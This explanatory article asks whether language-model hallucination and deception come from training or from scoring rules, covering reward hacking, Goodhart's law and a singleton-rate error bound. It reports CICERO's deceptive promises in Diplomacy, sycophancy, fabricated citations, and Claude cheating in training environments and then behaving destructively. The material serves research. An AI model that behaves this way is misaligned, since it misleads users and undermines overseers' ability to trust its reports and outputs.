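# Whether deception and hallucination in AI systems arise from training or from evaluation criteria

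## Background: false statements, deception, and how language models are trained and graded

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some are confidently false, and researchers call these *hallucinations*. Models also agree with users who are mistaken, and sometimes report that they have finished work they have not done. Much of the research literature calls such behaviour *deception*. Some researchers attribute these failures to how developers train the models, and others to the tests developers use to decide which model is better.

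### How developers make and select a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages, and the first stage of training is *pretraining*. Developers gather text from across the internet, filter it, and run it through a neural network, which is a large set of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Given the words so far, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one). When the prediction is poor, the training algorithm adjusts the connection strengths slightly. Repeating this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any text plausibly. The training text contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels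 marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on example answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, something rates them, and the algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely. Sometimes the ratings come from people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions paid crowd workers whose tasks include choosing the answers they prefer. For mathematics and programming, a program can rate responses by comparing the result with a known answer or by running the code. Companies mix these sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says its reward signals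 are meant to capture qualities including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that their relative weights shape the finished model's behavior.

Few developers publish their whole training process. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how long each part took. The larger model needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, roughly 47 for the base model and nine for post-training. The two stages overlap in content. Late in base-model training, the team added text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The team also tested early, assembling a suite of tests to guide decisions about the base model, such as which mix of text to train on, and comparing small trial models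 before committing to the large one.

Such a test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use a benchmark called SimpleQA. It has 4,326 short factual questions, including one about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of models, either by benchmark scores or by users' votes. Scoring rules vary a good deal. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several chatbots repeatedly over ten weeks, and *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives their scores on five criteria, including whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty. Many better-known benchmarks only count correct answers.

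Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until a model meets their specifications, then decide whether to release it. OpenAI described its process in a May 2025 post. A candidate model went through benchmark-style evaluations of mathematics, coding and chat, hands-on trials by staff, safety checks, and a comparison in which a small share of users tried the new version. The company also evaluated models for hallucination and deception, but it used the results more to track progress than to block a launch. In the post, it committed to treating both problems as possible grounds for blocking a release.

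### Hallucination: false to the world or false to the prompt

On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, asked three chatbots what the initials PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The Production Guild of Great Britain is one body that uses the initials. All three chatbots answered without searching the web, and none said it did not know or asked where the initials had come up. The three invented answers have almost nothing in common, so the chatbots were probably not repeating a mistake from a shared source.

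A *hallucination* here is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Plausibility is part of the definition because it makes the error harmful. The invented fund looks exactly like a real one, down to the stock exchange. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower definition, which compares a model's output with its training data and prompt, and treats agreement with the world as a separate matter called factuality. An output is an *intrinsic* hallucination when it conflicts with the prompt, and an *extrinsic* one when it conflicts with the training data and the prompt neither supports nor refutes it.

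Examples from Bang and colleagues show that the two standards can lead to different judgments of the same answer. In one, a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they were held. If the model answers "Paris", it is right about the world but contradicts the document, so the answer is an intrinsic hallucination. In another, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and the model praises its collection of novels, which is an extrinsic hallucination. In a third, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked late in 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. Bang and colleagues do not count this false answer as a hallucination, because it agrees with everything the model had available.

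On the wider definition, the Tokyo answer is a hallucination and the Paris answer is not. The wider definition suits factual tests because a grader has a reference answer but no information about the training data, so the Tokyo and bookshop answers are both marked wrong. The narrower categories are more useful for working out what went wrong. Newer data or a web search would correct the Tokyo answer, whereas the right reply about Storyhouse is to admit ignorance. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) makes a related complaint about the common division of errors into unfaithful ones (at odds with the input) and unfactual ones (at odds with the world). That division, it argues, confuses the source of an error with the standard used to detect it. Finding that an answer is false does not show that the model lacked the true one.

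### Deception: whether a strategy is needed

In ordinary speech, deception implies an intention to mislead, and it is unsettled whether language models have intentions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid this problem by defining deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition does not require the system to literally believe or want anything, only that its behaviour regularly tends to create false beliefs and that this pattern results from optimising for something besides accuracy.

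Park and colleagues' leading case is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England that it would defend the same waters, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. The goal of winning explains this pattern. They also include *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, where the goal is the user's approval. They leave out chatbots that are merely inaccurate, on the ground that such errors do not systematically manipulate anyone. This distinction is hard to maintain, because they do include models whose training to imitate human text leads them to repeat common misconceptions, and pretraining consists of imitating text.

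Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, define deception more narrowly, drawing on biologists' theories of animal signalling. They call a signal deceptive when the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the signaller's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby benefits or might benefit the signaller. A model that invents a citation because it has no access to the real reference has made an error, even if the invention happens to please the user, because the benefit is accidental. Inventing citations becomes deception, with no need to establish intent, when the behaviour looks like a strategy: the false signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the model rises, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled experiments show that it changes what the receiver believes and does.

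Chen and colleagues insist on a strategic element in deception because they think deception and hallucination need different remedies. They recommend better data and calibration for hallucination, and adversarial testing, causal analysis and governance for deception. They also sort deception by whether it occurs in outward signals such as bluffs and flattery, in stated reasoning that does not match the process behind an answer, or in manipulation of the surroundings, such as gaming an evaluation. Their criteria are usefully observable, but if training rewards confident invention, a hallucinated fact could come to meet all of them and so count as deception. The definition also still refers to the signaller's own belief, so applying it to a language model would require finding and measuring that belief.

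Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, place hallucination and scheming on a single scale of deception. They say they follow Park's definition but omit its clause about pursuing some other outcome. Their definition therefore covers any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, including hallucination. At the low end is *behavioural* deception, in which misleading output is a side effect of training. At the high end is *strategic* deception, which requires evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its output for that reason. *Scheming*, in which a system covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate, also belongs at the high end.

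The case for a single scale rests on examples such as a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it as a treatment for anxiety. The model may have lacked the information and produced a likely-sounding sentence, it may have had access to the negative evidence but been rewarded by human raters for agreeing with users, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. Because the sentence is the same in every case, Shi and colleagues think its place on the scale must be inferred from evidence about the process that produced it. They agree with Chen's group that the remedy depends on that placement, since changing the training signals should correct a side effect but may not correct a strategy.

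They also distinguish fabrication from omission and from *pragmatic distortion*, which is framing true statements to mislead. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed test fabrication, but only nine test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion, so a good score is little evidence that a model doesn't mislead by selection or emphasis.

Park's original wording is more useful than either of its successors for separating the effects of training from those of evaluation, because it focuses on incentives. The test is whether the false beliefs serve some goal or reward, regardless of conscious intent. By this test, a stray wrong date is only a hallucination, flattery that raises a model's approval ratings is deception, and a fabricated claim of success that earns a reward can be both.

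### Calibration and abstention

An error does less harm when the system has indicated that it might be wrong. *Calibration* means that the probabilities a system gives match how often it turns out to be right. If a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on 100 days, the forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30 of those days, but not if it rains on 60. Kalai and colleagues take the weather comparison from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who in 1982 set the stricter requirement that the match hold at every level of probability the forecaster uses. Similarly, when a calibrated language model gives each of a set of answers a 70% chance of being correct, about 70% of them should be correct.

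Calibration is different from knowledge. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days are more likely to be wet. Calibration can also be easier for a model that knows less. A small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, as OpenAI observes, while a model that knows some has to work out how far to trust each answer. Calibration also doesn't rule out hallucination, since a model that gave only false answers, each with 0% confidence, would have no calibration error.

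A calibrated model can decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Abstention* means not answering, for example by saying "I don't know". Each factual question can therefore end in a correct answer, an error or an abstention, and a count of correct answers does not show how the rest divide between the other two. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1, answering factual questions from memory, abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. Whether users are better off depends on how much a wrong answer harms them, and any scoring rule has to give that harm some weight.

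### The question

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, flatter users, or report work they have not done. One explanation is that these failures are accidents of training that better engineering could remove. Another is that they result from what the field measures and rewards as capability. Which explanation fits a given failure, and what evidence would distinguish between them?

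## The two explanations and what each predicts

### Failures as accidents

The classic statement of the accident explanation is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It defines an accident as a case where designers have a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system they build for it causes harm they did not expect. The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

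Designers may write down the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can turn off its camera, and one that earns reward only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way. Sometimes the designers know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, so they train on an easier substitute, such as whether any dirt is visible. Learning can also go wrong when the objective is right, because the data were poor or the model was too simple. A robot may then repeat habits from an office in a factory, where they are dangerous. An invented citation could likewise result from a reward for answers that look well sourced, from raters who have no time to look up references, or from thin training data on an obscure subject.

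This way of speaking is still common. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which defines the field as the study of what causes "unintended behavior". Some writers use "accident" more narrowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. The wider sense is more useful for chatbots, because people often disagree about whether a model misleads anyone "knowingly".

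Even a correct objective can produce the wrong behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes programs trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the programs tended to run past it to the end of the level. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward during training, so the programs could not learn from the reward which of the two was intended.

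Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use the term only when a system can still do the intended task in the new situation but its behaviour fits some other goal, so a program that merely breaks down does not qualify. In one of their examples, they gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown quantities. The model learned to ask for the unknowns before answering. It asked "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

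By this definition, a model that knows a date but gives a different one may have misgeneralised a goal, but a model that invents a date it never learned has not, because it could not have given the right one. This distinction affects the remedy because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, improving a system's general abilities may help if it is incompetent in new situations, but may only make it better at pursuing a wrong goal if it has learned one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a badly written objective and a misgeneralised goal can also occur together.

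*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence for the accident explanation. Developers assemble post-training data from separate batches, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, but the batches also contain accidental patterns. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The model gave the right sum, but something in the wording triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

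Murray and colleagues built an automated search for such misplaced habits and ran it on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Depending on the model, between 9% and 52% of the search's final outputs contained an unwarranted contradiction. Because the search was designed to find failures, these figures don't measure how often users encounter them. The team also traced many of the failures of Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to particular patterns in that data, and altered the data in experiments to establish the cause.

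Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead studied whether models fail consistently in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into *bias*, a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong result, and *variance*, inconsistency between attempts. On science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned or acted for longer. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

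The scoring rule may still be to blame when a model's errors are inconsistent. A model that guesses an unknown birthday may give a different date each time, which counts as variance. But it always answers instead of abstaining, and a test that counts only correct answers encourages that.

Dario Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* defends a cautious version of the accident view. Amodei, lead author on the 2016 paper and now head of Anthropic, compares training to growing something rather than building it, and says many things can go wrong in the process. He rejects the claim that training inevitably leads powerful systems to seek power or deceive people. He thinks developers can fix any one problem once they know about it, but there may be a vast number of problems, and developers may discover some too late.

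### Failures as results of what the field rewards

The structural explanation has three versions, the weakest of which is that scoring lets errors persist. Kalai and colleagues trace the original errors to pretraining, which produces some falsehoods even when the text is error-free and no benchmark is involved. Developers have ways to reduce these errors, but they choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by scores that treat "I don't know" as a failure. A technique that replaces wrong answers with abstentions can therefore make a model look worse. Kalai and colleagues still call hallucination an "unintended outcome" of training and evaluation, so their position overlaps with the accident explanation.

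A stronger claim is that scoring produces failures that would otherwise be rare or absent. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) sets out this possibility for invented citations. A made-up citation is as good as a real one to an evaluator who does not look it up, and looking it up takes considerable effort. Training on these evaluators' judgments could teach a model to invent citations. This would be *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without accomplishing the intended task. Making the model larger would not by itself remove the problem.

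The strongest claim is that the field's definition of capability makes deception count as success. *Reading Turing in 2026* (Porcino, 2026) argues that AI inherited from Alan Turing's imitation game the habit of judging a machine by its effect on a human judge. On this view, sycophancy and hallucination are "not accidental glitches", and deception can be the best strategy available. This philosophical and historical argument is hard to refute, because if false answers persisted after a change of scoring rule, its defenders could reply that the underlying definition of intelligence had stayed the same. But it implies that models should deceive less when graders check facts than when they go by impressions, which can be tested.

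Chen and colleagues' survey *AI Deception* also denies that deception is a bug, but for a different reason. It calls deception an intrinsic companion of advanced intelligence, which suggests that deception would grow with ability regardless of the scoring rule. Its account of how deception starts combines both explanations in a "deception ladder" that begins with imitation of misleading text, continues with rewards that differ from what developers want, and ends with goal misgeneralisation.

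### Goodhart's law

The structural explanation relies heavily on Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Amodei and colleagues apply the idea to their cleaning robot. Under ordinary conditions, a robot that uses more bleach is probably cleaning more. But if its reward depends on the amount of bleach it uses, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

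*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- *Regressional:* the measure tracks the goal only imperfectly. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will miss some of the best ones.
- *Extremal:* hard optimisation leads to unusual cases, where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
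- *Causal:* the measure and the goal go together without one producing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers that also tend to be long. A program that has learned to predict quality may favour length, and choosing its favourites then gives longer answers that are no better.
- *Adversarial:* the system under measurement manipulates the measure.

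How much harm results depends on the kind of mismatch. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model,

M = G + ξ,

where M is the measured score, G is the real goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Suppose G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Each extra point of M then brings, on average, half a point of G, so chasing the score is wasteful but still useful. If very large discrepancies are much more common than very large values of G, the relationship can reverse among the top scorers, and a higher M goes with a lower G. On a leaderboard like that, the very best scores would be a bad sign.

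The law explains how competent designers with a sensible measure can still get bad results, and why those results may worsen as they optimise harder. It does not favour either explanation. Amodei and colleagues list it among the causes of accidents, while *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses it to criticise the field's overemphasis on metrics.

It also doesn't fit accuracy scoring well. Guessing does increase the number of correct answers, so the score still tracks what it counts, but wrong answers carry no penalty. That is closer to the example of the robot and the vase, where the objective covers only part of the situation.

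### Why "training or evaluation" is the wrong division

The two explanations do not correspond to training and evaluation, because training itself involves evaluation. Pretraining minimises the *loss*, which measures how much probability the model gave to each actual next word. In reinforcement learning, the reward is both a grade and the signal used to change the model. Pretraining alone also produces some errors, so an error can be unavoidable under a given objective even when no benchmark is involved.

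A failure can also be both unintended and systematic. Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that bad objectives come from general causes that make good ones hard to write, not just from lapses by individual designers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examined three of their categories against real cases to find what existing frameworks miss. A benchmark that every laboratory shares is easy to miss if each accident has to be traced to a step in somebody's design process.

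It is more useful to separate the *criterion*, the loss, reward or score that determines what earns credit, from the *method*, the rest of the training process (including the data, architecture, algorithm and instructions). Their effects could be tested by changing each while keeping the other fixed, and seeing which change affects the failure.

### The test in practice

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran experiments close to this design. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, to answer factual questions. One version of the training gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

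They also tried supervised fine-tuning with two sets of target answers. One set always contained the correct answer. The other replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" for every question the model had failed in all 256 attempts. This replacement changes the criterion, even though it is made through the data, because the target answers define what counts as right.

The table gives the average share of false answers across four benchmarks, when the model had no documents to consult.

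| Method | Criterion gives no credit for abstaining | Criterion favours abstaining over an error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 33.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.3% | 20.5% |

Changing the criterion cut false answers by about 42 percentage points under either method, while changing the method cut them by 12 or 13. The model's rate of false answers before this training was 53.1%, and training for accuracy alone raised it. These results support the claim that scoring can produce errors, at least in a model that has already been through post-training.

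The pattern was less consistent when the model could consult retrieved documents. The new criterion then reduced false answers by only 10 percentage points under fine-tuning, from 58.9% to 48.8%, but by 29 points under reinforcement learning, from 47.7% to 18.8%. The benefit of a better criterion can therefore depend on the training method.

In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin at random in more of the training levels made the programs less likely to run past it. *CoinRun* (2023) also describes a different learning algorithm that kept learning on the new levels without receiving any reward information there. Both changes in method reduced the failure while the criterion, the reward, stayed the same.

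Some episodes contain one failure of each kind. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks the model had come to see itself as a bad person. Anthropic then changed the instructions to invite cheating, explaining that it would help the company understand its training environments. The wider bad behaviour went away, even though the environments still allowed cheating and the criterion was therefore unchanged. The cheating can be attributed to the criterion, and the wider bad behaviour to the training method.

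Researchers who cannot retrain a model must rely on weaker evidence. Naboulsi asked twelve versions of open models, taken from different stages of training, 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions were about real but little-cited works, and others had no correct citation. If models invent references only because they cannot retrieve real ones, they should behave similarly on both kinds of question. If rewards are responsible, their behavior should differ, because an honest answer looks different in each case.

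Invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. But the rise was not concentrated on the questions that most encouraged invention, as Naboulsi had predicted. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in the base models as a group, as the reward account predicts. Ordinary instruction-following could also explain this, because a model trained to follow instructions will try to supply citations on request. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

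Benchmarks could make such comparisons easier. Shi and colleagues want the makers of new deception benchmarks to report whether they vary the incentive to deceive and whether they separate deception from lack of knowledge.

### What each explanation predicts

The table treats the accident explanation as a claim about method. Under the broad 2016 definition, a badly chosen reward is also an accident, so the two explanations would often predict the same thing.

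| Case | Accident explanation | Structural explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Errors are already present and follow gaps in the data or weaknesses in the model. | If scoring only lets errors persist, they are already present. If scoring produces them, they are rare until post-training. |
| Rival laboratories facing the same leaderboards | Failures vary with each laboratory's data and methods. | Failures are similar even where methods differ. |
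| A changed scoring rule, with the method fixed | Failures change little. | Failures fall once the new rule affects training or selection. If the definition of capability is at fault, the rule must also stop rewarding the impression made on a judge. |
| Failures that no score rewards | These are common and often peculiar. | These are rare, or are side effects of behaviour that some other score rewards. |

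Base models are an imperfect test of the two explanations. A base model continues text and may never attempt the answer a user wants, so a low rate of invented citations does not show that it is honest. A comparison with post-trained models needs to separate how often a model attempts an answer from how often it makes things up when it does.

Similar failures at rival laboratories are weak evidence for the structural explanation. Amodei notes that AI companies broadly share their training techniques, which may therefore fail at several companies at once. Murray and colleagues also found misplaced habits in models from four competing companies, and a leaderboard is unlikely to reward a model for denying that 5 + 8 is 13. Large differences between laboratories would be more informative, since they would show that a shared leaderboard does not make the failure inevitable.

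Failures that no score rewards are the best evidence for accidents, but it is hard to be sure that a particular failure was never rewarded. Murray and colleagues point out that the misplaced behaviours are often desirable elsewhere. Contradicting a user is right when the user is wrong, and some part of training may well have rewarded it. The habit could then have a structural origin even though it appears in a simple sum by accident.

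Changing the scoring rule is the most informative of the four, especially if one also measures what the change makes worse. If a laboratory can remove a failure by correcting its own reward, without making anything else worse, the failure was an accident in the ordinary sense. In the reinforcement-learning runs without documents, Wei and colleagues' better criterion cut false answers by two thirds but also lowered accuracy from 36.7% to 31.0%. The more truthful model would therefore rank below the other on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

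## How many false statements pretraining alone produces

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to pretraining, even when the training text has no errors. Their proof gives a minimum error rate for a model that has learned to predict such text well. Real training text contains errors, so real base models should have higher error rates.

### From writing text to judging it

Some models never err, which complicates the proof. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites documents from an error-free collection. But both are bad at predicting new text, so the proof has to use the fact that pretraining rewards prediction. It compares two tasks, writing text and judging whether a text is valid, and shows that a model that is bad at judging validity must make errors when it writes.

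A finite set of plausible texts is divided into V, the valid ones, and E, the errors. For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives no probability to E. The model has its own distribution, p̂. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, which is the chance that a text it writes contains an error.

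The judging task, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid", starts with a coin toss. On heads, draw a text from p, which will be valid. On tails, pick one of the errors in E, with every error equally likely. The task is to tell which kind of text came up. Any language model can attempt this, because it gives each text a probability. The rule is to call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to call it an error otherwise. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is how often this rule gives the wrong verdict. The theorem is

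err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the whole set of texts that the model rates above the threshold.

The factor of two comes from considering the two possible misjudgments separately. The first is an error that the model writes with a probability above the threshold, 1/|E|. Such an error comes up in the judging task with probability 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

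The other misjudgment is a valid text that the model rates too low. Suppose such texts make up 30% of the training distribution. They add 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate, because only half of the texts in the judging task are valid. If δ is zero, the model also assigns 30% of its probability to texts below the threshold. Very little of this can go to valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|. The rest, nearly 30%, must go to errors, which is again about twice the 15 points.

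The bound can be very tight, as an example with a single birthday shows. Suppose the model has no information about somebody's date of birth and can only reply with one of 365 dates, 364 of them wrong. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. The rule correctly rejects the 364 wrong dates but incorrectly rejects the true one, for a misclassification rate of one half. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

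If "I don't know" counts as a valid reply, a model that always gives it never errs. But if text of this kind always states a date, that reply has zero probability in the training distribution, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. A model can therefore avoid the errors by departing from the distribution it was meant to learn.

### Why training keeps the calibration term small

Pretraining discourages that departure. Its loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the training distribution, so the model does badly when it gives low probability to texts that actually occur. Let T be the set of texts above the threshold. Multiply the model's probability for every text in T by a number s, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The loss changes by

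log(1 − p̂(T) + s × p̂(T)) − p(T) × log s.

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), which has absolute value δ. If the model gives T a probability of 60% while the training distribution gives it 50%, the slope is 0.1 and a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. A very simple adjustment could therefore improve a model with a sizeable δ, and training should make that adjustment if the network is flexible enough.

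This is a weak requirement, because a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability also has a δ of zero. Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of miscalibration. It compares how much probability the model and the training text give to the same set of texts, whereas calibration usually means that a forecaster's stated confidence matches the results. A model that answered "I don't know" exactly when it lacked a fact could therefore still have a large δ.

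Adding abstentions to the training text would only partly help. The model would learn how often writers decline to give a date, but they decline when they don't know it, which has little to do with whether the model can give it correctly. An obituary writer knows the date of birth even if it never appeared in the model's training data.

### Facts that follow no pattern

The theorem is useful only if we can tell when judging will be hard. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already treated the hardest case, *arbitrary* facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. It distinguishes these from *systematic* facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and correctly compare pairs it has never seen, but it cannot derive arbitrary facts from a rule. The 2023 proof left out prompts and abstentions,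 which the later theorem covers.

In the later version, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Some answers will be missing from the training data. To estimate how much these gaps matter, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next example concerns a new fact is roughly the share of examples so far whose fact has appeared exactly once. This is because, if we remove one example at random, its fact is missing from the remaining data precisely when it appeared only once.

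For a question missing from the data, the model's output cannot depend on the correct answer. One may as well imagine somebody choosing the answer after training has finished. Whatever verdicts the threshold rule has already given on the possible answers, it will on average be wrong half the time in the 50/50 task. Missing facts therefore push the misclassification rate up to about half their share, and doubling it returns the full share. With a probability of at least 99%,

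err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the *singleton rate*, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by N. |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The square-root term allows for an unlucky sample.

This bound could not be much higher, because a simple program comes close to it. The program memorises every answer in its training data. On the remaining questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its δ is zero, and its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

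### The birthday example with numbers

In the usually quoted example from OpenAI's September 2025 preprint, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This example leaves out the correction terms. The table includes all of them except δ, assuming 364 wrong dates for each person.

| Training examples | Singleton rate | Loss from 2/\|E\| (points) | Loss from sample size (points) | Lower bound on errors |
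|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 20% | 0.5 | 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 20% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 19.3% |

The constants are the same in the preprint and in the proof that Kalai and colleagues published as a supplement to the *Nature* article. The 35 is 6 ln 300, about 34.2, rounded up. With fewer than roughly 330,000 examples the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. This happens because the proof uses conservative estimates, and it doesn't mean that a model trained on less data makes fewer mistakes. Any miscalibration also lowers the bound. A δ of 5 percentage points would reduce it to about 13% in the middle row.

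The 20% is a share of examples, not of people. In a million examples, it means 200,000 people whose birthdays appear once, while Einstein's may appear thousands of times. The error rate is also calculated for questions that occur in the same proportions as in the training text. It should be higher for a user who asks mostly about obscure people and much lower for one who asks about celebrities. Nearly all national capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem predicts nothing about them, and base models rarely get them wrong.

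### Errors that the singleton rate does not explain

Invented references are harder to explain. Authors want people to find their work, so a paper's title usually appears in several places, such as a journal, a personal web page, a CV and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect a low singleton rate for references and see no statistical need for models to invent them. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a network has to store much besides titles. A database built from the same training text would be better at recalling references.

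Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. Language models process tokens instead of letters, and may receive the word as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. An older example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It has no way to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", because the pronoun that determines the right choice is more than two words back. It must therefore be wrong at least half the time on an even mix of sentences about women and men.

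The preprint lists several more causes, including questions unlike anything in the training data, problems that take too much computation to solve, and falsehoods copied from that data. The accident explanation fits most of these well. A better architecture fixed the counting errors, and cleaner data would remove some of the copied falsehoods.

Singleton errors fit the division between training and evaluation criteria less well. They appear even when the data are clean and the model meets its training objective. They therefore come from a criterion, as the structural explanation holds, but that criterion is the prediction loss, not a benchmark.

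### Experimental tests

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

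A slope of one half need not contradict the theorem, because the bound also subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a good deal between models and datasets, so they use the theorem to predict the direction of the effects rather than particular rates.

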